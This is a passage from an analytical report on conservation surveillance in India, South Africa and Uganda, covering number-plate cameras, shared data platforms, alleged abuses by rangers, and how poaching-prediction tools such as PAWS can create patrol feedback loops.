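Two years later, there is no sign that the department has published any findings, disciplined anyone or made a new rule for the cameras. It may have done some of this privately, but the villagers to whom Mishra promised transparency would have no way of knowing. Simlai complained in 2025 that the department had tried to discredit him instead of talking to him. The University of Cambridge's conservation researchers say in *Social and Political Implications of Conservation Technology* that the research contributed to a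 case before the Supreme Court of India.

Conservation groups reacted cautiously. Fauna & Flora International, a British-based charity, asked Simlai to help it write guidelines for its projects in various countries. Indian organisations said little in public, although researchers told him privately that the same things happened at their own sites. A friend who worried about the consequences if Simlai went to court asked whether researchers would now need permission from village assemblies. Simlai thinks they should, but accepts that projects with short deadlines tend to prioritise counting tigers.

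Simlai, who trained as a wildlife biologist, considers the equipment crucial to conservation and does not want it banned. He has asked for clear rules on its use, consultation with villagers, more openness from the forest department and training for local staff. After the paper came out, a women's group in Ramnagar, the town beside the reserve, invited him to speak. The women told him they had always been scared of the cameras, but with tigers nearby and their rights to the land and forest in doubt, they had never thought about the cameras in terms of privacy or consent.

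## How did anti-poaching systems in South Africa and Uganda become linked to police and army work?

At Corbett, most of the harm came from individual staff who could open and share pictures as they pleased. Around Kruger National Park in South Africa and in several Ugandan parks, however, cooperation with the police and army is official policy. Rangers in both countries face armed poachers, and many of the parks lie along national borders.

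Much of the recent evidence comes from one investigation by three journalists, supported by the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds reporting. *The green panopticon* (Ngwenya) covers South Africa, and *The tech inside Uganda’s militarised conservation state* (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026) covers Uganda. Oxpeckers, a South African investigative newsroom, published both. *The War on Poaching Has Gone Full Tech Dystopia* (Schramski, Oluka and Ngwenya) covers both countries. The three articles reuse many of the same interviews, so they count as one source. The agencies' own documents confirm some of the journalists' findings.

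### Number plates at Kruger

South African National Parks (SANParks) is the state agency that runs Kruger. In late 2022, the government's news service, SAnews, listed number-plate recognition among the park's new security measures, along with radar and night flights with infrared cameras (*KNP beefs up security at Kruger this festive season*, 2022). Kruger had earlier used plate cameras to catch speeding drivers by timing each car between two points.

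The most detailed description is in a tender document, SANParks' *Installation, integration, monitoring and maintenance of automatic number plate recognition (ANPR)* (2025), which invites companies to extend and maintain the network for five years. The existing cameras and software come from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer. The tender lists eleven sites. Three entrance gates and the park's joint operation centre already had cameras, and SANParks wanted to add them at three bridges, two road junctions inside the park and two border posts.

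At the sites inside the park, SANParks planned to combine a plate reader, a thermal camera and an ordinary video camera with a built-in microphone. The system has to read South African and foreign plates and flag any vehicle without a visible plate. It sends its data to the control room at Skukuza, the park's headquarters, and to a second control room elsewhere, where staff monitor the cameras around the clock. SANParks says the second room can respond to "customer needs", which suggests that a contractor runs it.

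The agency also wanted encrypted video and two-step log-ins for remote access. These are sensible protections against outsiders, but they don't limit what an authorised user can look up.

The new sites may not all be working yet. SANParks asked bidders to keep their offers open until April 2026, ten months after the original deadline (SANParks, 2025).

Staff can check each passing car's plate against a list of wanted vehicles and act on a match straight away, which affects few drivers. They can also search the plate log afterwards to find out who drove along a certain road on a certain day, which could affect every driver in the log.

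The documented arrests in South Africa come from the first kind. Isaac Phaahla, a SANParks spokesperson, said in News24's *Catching poachers and going cashless* (2023) that the cameras checked whether cars had been stolen and had already led to the arrest of two people in a Toyota Hilux that the system had flagged. He did not say whether the two were suspected poachers. Poachers may well drive stolen cars, but so do other criminals, and the arrests would have been just as lawful if the pair had been ordinary visitors. The check requires a list of stolen cars, which presumably comes from the police, so information almost certainly passes from the police to the park, whether or not any passes back.

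The cameras also cover people who never enter Kruger. Ngwenya describes cameras on poles near Orpen Gate that monitor both sides of a highway, and a licence plate reader at the entrance to the Southern African Wildlife College, which trains rangers. The Black Mambas, a private anti-poaching unit, patrol 20,000 hectares of neighbouring reserves. Software in their control room logs the plate, time and position of every vehicle that crosses the perimeter. As at Kafue, anyone who wants to see a record might have trouble finding out who holds it.

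### A platform that began at the border

CMORE, the platform that connects Kruger's rangers with other services, was originally a border-security tool. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a state research body, developed it because guarding South Africa's borders requires several departments to work together. Armscor, the state's arms-buying agency, paid for the early work. CSIR's *A platform for shared awareness* lists the US State Department's law-enforcement bureau as a funder of a later version. ITWeb Africa reported that the CSIR had also helped South Africa's army test technology for protecting the borders, where both soldiers and police work.

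CMORE is a data platform like EarthRanger. A ranger who finds fresh footprints near the Mozambican border can enter the location on a phone, perhaps with a photograph, and everyone else in the operation can see it at once. Without such a system, the next team might hear about the tracks hours later, or not at all.

The CSIR and SANParks began working together in 2013. According to CSIR, the two set up a control centre in the part of Kruger where rhino poaching was worst, with representatives from "various task forces and departments". The Department of Defence was one of the partners. A technical team logged information from sensors, rangers, other park staff and tourists, whom the park encouraged to watch for suspicious behaviour. CSIR's *Integrated security* calls CMORE's arrival a "major breakthrough" for the park's special operations team.

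In South Africa, then, CMORE began as a border-security system and was later used to protect wildlife, the reverse of what people usually mean by mission creep. Geography partly explains this. Johan Jooste, the retired major general who designed Kruger's modern anti-poaching strategy, has said that three quarters of the poaching in the park in 2013–14 came from Mozambique. An armed group crossing that border at night concerns both the soldiers guarding it and the rangers protecting rhinos.

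The army described its role similarly, telling Ngwenya that its soldiers were in Kruger on border patrols, known as Operation Corona, to deter "cross-border illegal activities inside the park". Annecke (2016), by contrast, describes a military intervention against rhino poaching and warns that its costs might threaten the sustainability of conservation areas. Both descriptions can be right, since poachers who walk in from Mozambique are crossing a border illegally.

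It is well established that South African agencies share data, but much less clear what they share. CMORE's maker, the CSIR, advertises data sharing, and Jooste told Ngwenya that staff had combined intelligence from different agencies every day and recorded it on the platform. The CSIR says users can control who receives information, so a manager could presumably let soldiers see footprints but not number plates. It isn't public whether Kruger's managers do this, or whether the plate cameras send data to CMORE automatically. SANParks told Ngwenya that information about its surveillance was "highly confidential", and the police did not answer a question about sharing plate data.

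CMORE has also spread to work unrelated to crime. During the Covid-19 pandemic, health workers used its phone app to screen households, collecting more than three million records, according to CSIR's *Information sharing for better decision making*. There is no sign that police or rangers saw any of those records. But soldiers and anti-poaching teams used the same software, so the privacy of households' answers depended on how well the managers kept the projects apart.

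### Radar that looks for people

Kruger also has a radar system, called the Meerkat, built to find people. SANParks (2016) announced that it would "detect, classify, monitor and track humans" across a wide area. Phaahla told News24 that this type of system is normally used to follow ships at sea. The Meerkat also has cameras, and the park can move it to wherever poaching is getting worse.

The radar in Kruger is easier to defend than the cameras in Corbett's buffer zone. Visitors to Kruger mostly have to stay in their cars, so there is reason to question someone on foot near rhinos at night, which is not true of a woman carrying firewood in Corbett's buffer zone. The radar also detects movement without identifying people, and it covers an area where few people have a lawful reason to be after dark.

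The same reasoning wouldn't work near a town, where people walk to work, visit relatives and fetch water. The CSIR says the latest Meerkat uses AI to classify what it detects and can operate in "peri-urban environments", meaning the edges of towns.

### Armed raids in Justicia and Huntingdon

The most serious allegations around Kruger come from Justicia and Huntingdon, two villages on its boundary. Mbuelo Laura Mashau, a geographer, studied both in research published in 2022 that covers events going back about a decade. Mashau questioned respondents in person using a questionnaire and chose them by systematic random sampling, which usually means approaching households at a fixed interval, such as every fifth one. According to Schramski and colleagues, 88.7 per cent of respondents in Justicia and 98.7 per cent in Huntingdon reported armed raids on homes. Between 95.4 and 100 per cent across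 the two villages said security forces beat or tortured suspected poachers.

The sampling makes this better evidence of how common the problem was than a few interviews with victims would be. At least 75 people must have answered in Huntingdon, because a single "no" in a smaller group would have brought the result below 98.7 per cent.

The near-unanimous answers about raids are ambiguous. Respondents in Huntingdon may have meant that security forces had raided almost every home, or only that raids happened in their village, which could be true with far fewer raids. Even on the more cautious reading, armed raids were common knowledge in both villages. The journalists' accounts of killings also differ. Schramski and colleagues write that everyone surveyed in Huntingdon said suspected poachers were killed inside the park. In the Pulitzer Center version, all respondents reported being "aware"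 of such killings, which does not mean they had seen one.

Residents blamed rangers, soldiers and other security staff. They described roadblocks where officers searched for animal parts, and helicopters that flew low enough to shake roofs and wake children. They said a helicopter overhead meant a raid was coming. One resident said the security forces would "kick your door down". Others described torture during interrogations.

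The survey does not show that sensors caused the raids. Schramski and colleagues write that the security forces often acted on surveillance data, but people inside a house can rarely know whether a plate match, a radar track or a neighbour's tip-off prompted the raid. Tip-offs are common. SAnews reported that residents "often" gave information that led to arrests and convictions. The helicopters are a form of surveillance and clearly frightened people, but they would have accompanied a raid whatever had prompted it.

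To connect the raids with the technology, an investigator would need records of specific operations that show what information came in and who decided to act on it. CMORE may well contain some of those records.

A spokesperson for Kruger told Schramski and colleagues that SANParks was "not aware of these allegations" and that its jurisdiction lay within the park. But in 2022, SAnews reported that SANParks investigators had already worked successfully outside Kruger and would join other law-enforcement agencies in neighbouring villages to look for people who supplied rifles, recruited poachers or sold horn. This doesn't show that the investigators took part in the raids Mashau's respondents described.

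Conditions may have improved since then. Annette Hübschle, a researcher at the University of Cape Town who has studied Kruger for many years, told the journalists of a "marked improvement" in how the authorities dealt with communities. But Hübschle also said that the security infrastructure had not been dismantled, and that the loss of foreign funding for social programmes had shifted attention back towards force.

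### A drive to a land-rights meeting

A resident whom the journalists call Anika said the cameras near Kruger give her "a low-grade anxiety." She had passed tall poles and cameras near a college and said the system had logged her truck twice. She now wonders whether driving to a community meeting about land rights would get her number plate flagged. She said people begin to censor their own movements.

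No public evidence shows that the police or the park used plate data to track people at such a meeting. The fear of political use around Kruger still has some basis, because a camera logs every car, and a later search could pick out the vehicles that had gathered near a village hall. Land is also a sensitive subject for a park with a long history of dispossession on its borders. But unlike stopping cars on a list of stolen vehicles, following land activists would require someone to decide to look for them.

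The fear can do harm even if nobody is watching. If Anika stays at home, the meeting loses a participant, much as the women at Corbett stopped singing near cameras that might have been switched off. Because of the secrecy, she can't tell a camera that looks for stolen cars from one used to follow activists. A published rule on who can search the plate log, and for what, might reassure her.

A local community leader told Schramski and colleagues that tighter security had made some residents feel "safer and freer". This is plausible in an area with armed gangs and stolen cars, and it's easy to overlook when investigating abuses. The same leader complained that officers often questioned suspects and then released them without telling the community what had happened. Those residents seem to want both the protection and an explanation of how it works.

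### Jooste's defence

Jooste oversaw security in South Africa's national parks from 2012 to 2020 and has defended the military style of the work more fully than anyone else. He told Ngwenya that it was "a professional response to necessity" because poachers came armed and rangers had to be able to face them every day. He said surveillance and early warning were meant "to avoid unexpected contact and exchange of fire".

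Better information could save the lives of both rangers and poachers. Two armed groups that meet by accident in thick bush at night are likely to shoot, and SANParks reported catching ten suspected poachers and seizing six firearms between July and September 2022. If rangers know where the other group is, they can wait for help, bring dogs or choose a safer place to make an arrest.

In *An Appraisal of Green Militarization to Protect Rhinoceroses in Kruger National Park*, Jooste and Ferreira also answer the academic critics. They argue that poaching threatened the survival of both rhino species in Kruger, and that anti-poaching work was one part of a wider approach. Both were senior figures at SANParks, where Sam Ferreira is the large-mammal ecologist. They were defending their own programme, but they also knew it better than most critics could.

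Jooste's case is limited because it mainly concerns what happens inside the park. Finding an armed gang near a rhino can justify radar and a shared map, but not kicking down a door in Huntingdon. Jooste has said that he always told his rangers to make sure nobody could accuse them of abusing their authority outside the park, yet many of Mashau's respondents accuse rangers and soldiers of doing so. Jooste may have been sincere, but his instruction is weak evidence of how people behaved on night raids.

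Critics also disagree with Jooste about where the military approach came from. Ashwell Glasson, a South African conservation researcher, told Ngwenya that it had roots in the colonial and apartheid periods, when ranger forces had a paramilitary structure and a policing role. If Glasson is right, Kruger's rangers were already a police-like force when the new technology gave them better information.

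### EarthRanger in Uganda

Uganda's main system is EarthRanger, donated by the Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation. The Uganda Wildlife Authority, the state agency that manages the country's protected areas, began using it at Murchison Falls National Park in 2021. The authority has since extended it to Queen Elizabeth and Kidepo Valley national parks and the Pian Upe reserve, and told Oluka and colleagues that it planned to add four more parks.

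Collars on elephants and lions send their positions to the platform. Rangers on patrol add reports from their phones. Hidden camera traps and sound recorders monitor places where poaching is common. Rangers who spoke anonymously said that drones made at least four flights a day at Murchison Falls. Each park has a joint operations command centre that collects the information and sends it to a central hub at the authority's headquarters in Kampala. Annet Tuheisomwe, who heads the authority's prosecution unit, said that other systems should now feed into EarthRanger "so that we are able to analyse everything at once".

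The platform also alerts staff by WhatsApp or text message when a collared elephant crosses a geofence, a boundary that managers draw on the digital map. Staff can then try to turn the elephant back before it reaches crops. The platform sends another type of alert when something comes too close to a chosen object or place.

These boundary alerts depend on location data, which come from collars on elephants and trackers on vehicles. A herder carries neither, so he appears on the map only if a camera, drone or sound recorder detects him or a ranger reports him. EarthRanger therefore follows animals, vehicles and rangers continuously but records only scattered sightings of villagers, a difference blurred by some descriptions of the system as a "digital dragnet". That could change if managers connected more cameras, and the authority has added or plans to add long-range thermal cameras and vehicle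 speed monitors.

Ecoscope is a program that turns EarthRanger data into maps and charts. Schramski and colleagues warn that it could help officials reconstruct people's "patterns of life", but only if someone supplied it with data from phones, vehicles or cameras. They give no example of Ugandan officials using it that way.

### Location records in court

EarthRanger has become part of criminal prosecution in Uganda. On 12 February 2026, Gift Kusemererwa, a ranger from Murchison Falls, testified against five men at the Wildlife Court in Kampala, a special court that hears cases from across the country. Prosecutors had charged the men with entering the park without permission, killing a young elephant and transferring a protected specimen. Kusemererwa entered coordinates from EarthRanger into a court laptop to show that the men had been at the scene on the date in the charge sheet. The case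 was still going on in mid-April.

The five men presumably weren't carrying trackers, so EarthRanger would have recorded where a ranger or a device was when somebody saw them. Linking the men to that spot still depends on the ranger's account or a picture. The coordinates make it harder for a witness to misremember the place or for a suspect to claim that an arrest happened somewhere else. But if a ranger reports something false, EarthRanger will store it with precise coordinates, which may make it look more reliable than it is.

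Tuheisomwe told Oluka and colleagues that the authority had succeeded in more than 80 per cent of cases in which it used EarthRanger evidence. The Wildlife Court has dealt with more than 2,500 cases since May 2017 and recorded at least 600 convictions, or roughly a quarter. The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't show how much EarthRanger improves the chance of a conviction. The court opened four years before EarthRanger arrived, and prosecutors probably have location records mainly when rangers caught someone in the park, when the case would be strong anyway. The 80 per cent figure also comes from the head of the unit that brings the cases, who did not say how many there were or what counted as success.

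Even an accurate location record helps most against people who were in the park, such as villagers who hunt antelope for food. It helps less against traffickers who buy ivory in a city and never enter the park. A villager caught hunting could in theory go to prison for several years. Moses Olinga, who manages the Uganda programme of the International Fund for Animal Welfare, told Schramski and colleagues that leading traffickers often made plea bargains and went free after paying a fine of about US$13,000.

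### Rangers and soldiers

The Uganda Wildlife Act of 2019 made the wildlife authority a paramilitary agency, which allows it to give rangers military-style training and combat weapons. The authority works with the army, the Uganda People's Defence Force, on joint operations and intelligence. The authority's ranger school at Murchison Falls is less than 200 metres from an army post. In early 2023, American special operations forces spent six weeks training rangers at Queen Elizabeth National Park, partly to help American and Ugandan forces work together more easily.

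Bashir Hangi, the authority's spokesperson, told Oluka and colleagues that the president had ordered soldiers to support the rangers because "we are thin on the ground". In 2022, the authority had one ranger for every 30 square kilometres, while the recommended figure is one for every five to ten. Several parks also lie on borders that armed groups have tried to cross. Hangi said that the authority commands the soldiers in the parks: "We are the ones who tell them what to do."

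A soldier who takes orders from a park warden during a patrol may still pass information to an army officer afterwards. In Uganda, the journalists found joint operations and intelligence sharing, and Hangi confirmed the joint operations. The journalists did not document any particular EarthRanger record going to the army. Uganda's evidence is therefore good for cooperation in general but weaker for data sharing than South Africa's, where the platform's maker describes a system that several services use together.

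The fear of political use is easier to understand in Uganda, where President Museveni's party has governed since the 1980s and has a record of cracking down on dissent. Christopher Day, a political scientist quoted by Schramski and colleagues, regards the wildlife sector as an auxiliary of the army that matters "not just for conservation, but also for regime security". Rosaleen Duffy, who also commented on the drone flights at Corbett, warned that security forces working with parks tend to be interested in everything the equipment records. She said park and charity staff often lack the training to keep the data secure.

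These are well-informed warnings about what could happen. The journalists do not identify an opposition politician, activist or protester whom the security forces tracked through EarthRanger. The Pulitzer Center version opens with the claim that people are "weaponising" conservation technology against communities, which goes further than the Ugandan cases it describes. Those cases involve arrests and alleged violence by rangers, who could have done the same without the platform. Paul Renaut of Survival International, a charity that campaigns for Indigenous peoples, similarly said of evictions from parks across Africa that new technology "reinforces long-standing strategies rather than introducing a new one".

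### Complaints near Murchison Falls

Charles Oyaka, aged 20, lives in Luwora, a village beside Murchison Falls. He told Oluka and colleagues that three rangers arrested him on 19 December 2025 while he was grazing cattle on his family's land. The rangers said he had entered the park. According to Oyaka, rangers beat him badly at a post near the River Ayago and later moved him to Paraa, inside the park. He said he spent the night there with five other detainees in a room so small that they took turns to sleep. Rangers beat them again before taking them to the police station in Masindi, he said, and one man fainted.

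A court in Masindi released Oyaka for lack of evidence. His father, Martin Okello, said a clerk then held back the release papers until he paid a bribe of 500,000 shillings, about US$135. Family members are now afraid to work in their own garden in case rangers accuse them of entering the park.

Oyaka's release gives some support to his claim that he was on family land, though a court can free someone simply because the prosecution has failed to prove its case. The account of the beatings is his own, and the journalists cite no medical record or testimony from the other detainees. His complaint resembles others in the area. Ben Okello, a local councillor who is not related to the family, said brutality by rangers was among residents' main complaints. Some residents were threatening to block the roads and stop selling food to the authority's staff. The Pulitzer Center version also mentions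 a 2025 Al Jazeera documentary, *Death in the Park*, about allegations that rangers at Murchison Falls had killed dozens of residents and hidden the evidence.

It is unclear whether surveillance contributed to Oyaka's arrest. Three rangers on foot could have come across a young man with cattle without a drone or an alert. Ben Okello, a councillor, said arrests had risen since the authority began using more surveillance technology, but that was his impression, and the authority had also been increasing its other work in the park. Rangers in Uganda make arrests and prosecutors use EarthRanger in court, but no one has yet shown that the platform led rangers to someone they then beat.

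Hangi replied that the authority flies its drones only over protected areas. "We don't go to communities," he said, and he denied that the staff were spying on anyone. But he also said they wanted to see what was happening along the park boundaries, and a drone flying inside the park can film a garden outside it. Tuheisomwe seemed to allow for this, saying that if devices captured information outside the park, staff would treat it as confidential. She added that only people committing crimes needed to worry, but that would probably not reassure a man whom a court had released for lack of evidence.

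Margaret Kasumba, the authority's head of law enforcement and operations, was more willing to admit a problem. She said the authority had not done enough to explain the technology to local people. Better explanations might ease people's fear of drones, but they wouldn't settle a dispute over where an arrest took place.

EarthRanger might show where the three rangers arrested Oyaka. If one of them was carrying a phone that reported its position that day, the authority should have a record of where they were at the time. Prosecutors use such records to place suspects inside a park, but they could also show that a suspect was outside it. The journalists do not say whether anyone in the Masindi case asked to see the records.

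## Do tools that predict poaching send rangers back to the same communities?

Patrol records can support a prosecution, and researchers have also used them, at Murchison Falls and elsewhere, to predict where rangers should look for poaching next. The best-known tool for this is the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS), which the computer scientist Milind Tambe and colleagues developed with park agencies and conservation charities. PAWS assigns risk scores to places rather than individuals, but a village beside a high-risk area will probably see rangers more often than one beside a low-risk area.

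Tools that predict poaching could create a feedback loop in which rangers find the most poaching where they patrol most, and the records of those patrols then send them back to the same places. PAWS has some protection against this, although one part of it can make the loop stronger.

Like CMORE in South Africa, PAWS grew out of security work. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a system that planned police patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007 and treated patrolling as a game against an attacker who studies the guards. The researchers later applied the idea to ferries, fare-dodgers on the Los Angeles subway and, eventually, poachers.

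### From patrol records to a risk map

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes how PAWS works. PAWS divides a park into cells of one kilometre by one kilometre. Murchison Falls has 4,613 cells. For each cell, the researchers enter about 20 facts about the land, such as the slope, the density of animals and the distance to the nearest river, road, village and patrol post.

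The researchers then add several years of patrol records from SMART. Rangers' GPS devices typically log a position every 30 minutes, and the researchers join up these points to estimate how far rangers travelled through each cell in each three-month period. They use this distance, rather than time, as their measure of patrol effort. For each period, they label a cell 1 if rangers found signs of poaching there and 0 if they did not.

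The software looks for patterns in three years of these records. It then estimates the chance that poachers will be active in each cell and that rangers will find the evidence. Older records are less useful because parks hire more staff, prices for wildlife products change and loggers open up new areas.

A separate program uses these scores to plan patrols. It looks for the routes where rangers are likely to find the most snares, given that each patrol must start and end at a patrol post and has a maximum length. But Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that rangers in Cambodia rarely kept to a single path, because they followed clues such as trampled grass. At the time, the risk maps were about to appear in SMART, but the route planner wasn't ready.

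### When "nothing found" means little

A snare that rangers find is proof that somebody put it there, but finding nothing doesn't prove that an area is clear, because rangers can walk past a wire hidden in long grass. Suppose an area holds ten snares, and a ranger who spends a day there has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. She will find none on about 60 per cent of days (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), and the chance that she finds none in six days is about 5 per cent. Finding nothing is therefore fairly good evidence that an area is clear after six days of searching, but nearly worthless after one.

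Most patrol records show no poaching. At Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, rangers found poaching in only 155 of 43,269 records, or 0.36 per cent. Software that treated every other record as proof that there was no poaching would learn mainly where rangers hadn't looked properly.

PAWS deals with this by training several classifiers, which are programs that sort cells into likely and unlikely places for poaching. It used 20 for each Ugandan park and ten for Srepok. Each classifier sets a different minimum level of patrol effort and ignores records of no poaching from cells where rangers did less than that. All of them keep every record of poaching, because a snare is evidence of poaching however short the patrol that found it. PAWS then combines their predictions, giving more weight to the classifiers that do better on records held back from training.

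Xu and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by an average of 0.10 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Their preferred version averaged about 0.70 to 0.78 in the three parks they studied. The maps are clearly better than guesswork, but a manager who treats them as fact will often be wrong.

### Two equal areas

Suppose two areas, A and B, each have ten snares, and poachers replace any that rangers remove. In a day of patrolling either area, rangers find 5 per cent of its snares on average, or half a snare. Last season, they spent six days in A and found three snares, and spent four days in B and found two.

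A manager who sends patrols wherever rangers found the most snares will prefer A, even though the areas are equal. If she sends all ten days' patrols there next season, rangers will find five snares in A and none in B, and B will look safe. If she divides the days in proportion to the finds, A will get six days and B four, as before, and the imbalance will continue however many seasons of data she collects.

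Dividing the number of snares found by the number of days patrolled solves the problem. Three snares in six days and two snares in four days both come to 0.5 a day. PAWS instead uses separate classifiers, which serve much the same purpose. Neither method works if nobody goes to B, because there is then no rate to calculate.

*Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a poaching predictor for north-east China. The researchers took a random sample of cells that rangers had never patrolled and entered them in the data as places without poaching. They reasoned that experienced rangers had stayed away because they expected to find nothing there. This may often be true, but the method builds the feedback loop into the data instead of correcting for it, because the software learns to treat places as safe when nobody has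 patrolled them.

The tool's first field test gives some reason to doubt the rangers' past choices of where to patrol. In October 2017, rangers spent two days in areas the software rated as risky but they had not patrolled often, and they found 22 snares. They found only seven on 34 further patrols that winter, which they attributed to China's tougher policy on poaching. Neither test had a comparison group, so it's hard to say how much the software helped.

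### A planner that prefers familiar ground

PAWS also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process. At Murchison Falls, the uncertainty was greatest in the south-east, where rangers had seldom patrolled. The route planner uses these estimates in a way that can keep rangers out of such places.

The planner marks a cell down when its prediction is uncertain:

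value of patrolling a cell = predicted chance of a find × (1 − β × uncertainty)

Here β is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much uncertainty lowers a cell's value. If β is 1, a rarely visited cell with a predicted chance of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5 is worth 0.20. A familiar cell with a predicted chance of 0.3 and an uncertainty of 0.1 is worth 0.27, so the planner ranks it higher.

Xu and colleagues chose this because rangers want patrols that are likely to find snares. That is a sensible aim in any one month for a manager with few staff. Over several years, it could bring back the loop, since predictions for the cells that rangers avoid remain uncertain. The researchers point out that a manager could instead send some patrols to the most uncertain cells to improve the data. Even a few days of patrols a season would give area B its own record.

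The often-repeated claim that PAWS increases snare detection by 30 per cent also comes from the cautious planner. The researchers calculated that figure on a computer rather than in the field, by comparing routes planned with and without the uncertainty penalty. They scored both sets of routes with a formula that includes the penalty, so the routes designed to do well on that formula were bound to score at least as well as the others.

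### Firewood in the crime records

Correcting for how hard rangers looked doesn't correct for what they recorded. Suppose area A borders a village and area B doesn't. Besides finding the three snares, rangers in A meet nine people collecting firewood and log each as "illegal activity". A now has 12 finds in six days, or two a day, while B still has 0.5 a day. A looks four times as bad as B, although both contain ten snares.

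More patrols won't correct this. If rangers go to A more often, they will meet more people with firewood, but the rate will stay at two per day of patrol. The calculation is right, but it measures how many people use the forest. Around Corbett, where some gathering in the buffer zone is legal, the label itself could be wrong.

Xu and colleagues guard against this by separating signs of poaching, such as snares, cartridges and dead animals, from other observations, such as campsites and cut trees. This only works if the people using the data keep the categories separate. Mongabay listed campfires and cut trees among the data that PAWS could use. Monica Harris of SMART, the partnership behind the patrol software, wrote that managers could set the predictions to target a particular illegal activity, such as logging. That made sense at the site she was describing, Rio Bravo, a private reserve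 in Belize where the main problems are logging and hunting with guns. In a park where the most common offence is gathering firewood, the same setting would map the places where poor people gather it.

The first PAWS field test shows how easily activities other than poaching can dominate the results. In *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, Gholami, Ford and colleagues report that rangers spent a month in two areas of Uganda's Queen Elizabeth park that the software had rated as risky. Their 25 findings included a dead elephant with its tusks removed and a store of ten antelope snares, but 19 were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. The researchers took these signs as evidence of places "where poachers are visiting". Some of the trespassers probably were poachers, but herders and honey gatherers also leave litter and ashes.

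PAWS also uses each cell's distance from the nearest village, so it can rate land near villages as either high or low risk. At Murchison Falls, most poaching happens near the edge of the park, so an accurate map would send rangers close to where people live. At the reserve in north-east China, experts told Gurumurthy and colleagues that the threat of snares was lower near villages.

### The field tests

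The second test at Queen Elizabeth was much larger. Gholami and colleagues counted only snaring and left out other observations, such as illegal cattle grazing. They chose 27 areas of nine square kilometres each, of which the software rated five as high-risk and 22 as low-risk. Rangers patrolled them over eight months without knowing the ratings. They recorded 15 snare sightings in 130 kilometres of patrols in the high-risk areas and four in 322 kilometres in the low-risk ones, so the rate per kilometre was about nine times as high in the high-risk areas.

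The totals are small, and three of the five high-risk areas had no snare sightings. The published numbers may also cover less than eight months. The two distances add up to 452 kilometres, and *Taking it for a Test Drive*, an earlier account by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, gives the same distance for five months.

At Murchison Falls, Xu and colleagues tested three levels of risk between November 2017 and March 2018. They chose areas that rangers had rarely patrolled and again kept the ratings secret. Rangers found poaching in 38 cells. The table adds together the two parts of the test, and its last column is calculated from the published figures.

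| Predicted risk | Cells patrolled | Cells with poaching | Distance patrolled | Cells with poaching per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 54 | 23 (43%) | 269 km | 8.6 |
| Medium | 55 | 12 (22%) | 115 km | 10.4 |
| Low | 23 | 3 (13%) | 58 km | 5.2 |

The share of cells where rangers found poaching rose with the risk level the software had assigned. Per kilometre patrolled, however, medium-risk cells produced slightly more finds than high-risk ones. Rangers covered about five kilometres in each high-risk cell and only two in each medium-risk cell, so some of the extra finds in high-risk cells may reflect a more thorough search. The per-kilometre figures are also biased, because each cell counts once however many snares it contains, so patrolling further after the first find adds distance but no finds. Xu and colleagues interpret the extra patrolling in high-risk cells as a sign that the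 rangers' own judgement agreed with the software.

The test at Srepok avoids most of this problem. Starting in December 2018, 72 rangers in teams of eight patrolled the sanctuary by motorbike. The researchers gave them the coordinates of 15 blocks, five each at high, medium and low predicted risk, and excluded the half of the sanctuary that rangers had patrolled most. In the first two months, rangers found poaching in 14 of 42 high-risk cells, five of 40 medium-risk cells and none of 36 low-risk cells. They patrolled similar distances at each level of risk (104, 111 and 84 kilometres, respectively). A second round had much the same result.

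This is the best evidence that PAWS can do more than repeat old patrol habits, because it picked out poaching in places rangers had rarely visited. But the researchers had deliberately chosen such places for the test. A manager who follows the cautious route planner might not send anyone there.

In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed over 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. This comparison is much weaker than the one between blocks, because the sanctuary had more than doubled its ranger force between 2016 and 2018 and many of the snares probably came from outside the test. Rangers found poaching in 32 cells that month, but in only 19 cells in the test blocks over the whole two months. None of these tests was designed to show whether finding more snares reduces poaching.

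### PAWS since the tests

In 2019, the developers hoped to bring PAWS to 800 parks through SMART. It isn't clear how many parks use it today. Harris wrote in an undated account that a trial version came with SMART 7 and that SMART and the Harvard team were still improving it.

SMART, which 1,200 sites use, is merging with EarthRanger into a platform called SERCA, according to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026). The developers expected to begin releasing SERCA before the end of 2026 and to phase SMART out later. Mongabay's report does not mention PAWS. Anyone who connects a predictor to SERCA will have to decide whether to count camera-trap sightings of people as evidence of crime.

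Many agencies would struggle to check such a decision. Rony García of the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala told Mongabay that everyone had collected a lot of data but that "very few people are really analyzing what is happening there". An agency that can't analyse its patrol records is unlikely to notice errors in a risk map.

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WildFlow, the newest version of the idea. WildFlow estimates the chance of poaching in a cell separately from the chance that a patrol would find it, which addresses the problem of empty records more directly. On past data, it did 7 per cent better than the best alternative at Murchison Falls and 10 per cent better at Queen Elizabeth, on a standard measure of accuracy.

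That result provides little information about neglected areas. Kong and colleagues built each month's data from the 20 cells with the most recorded poaching and neighbouring cells. WildFlow's advantage over a simpler model was also greatest near patrol posts, where rangers go most often.

The researchers plan trials at Murchison Falls and at Cross River National Park in Nigeria, in areas that rangers have rarely patrolled. They intend to hide the risk ratings from rangers and keep patrol effort similar across the groups, which would fix the main weakness of the earlier Murchison test. There is no sign of results yet.

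### The comparison with city policing

Much of the concern about feedback loops comes from research on police in American cities. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed records of drug crimes in Oakland, California, into a crime-prediction algorithm that its makers had published. Survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police had recorded most drug crimes in poorer and mostly non-white areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas.

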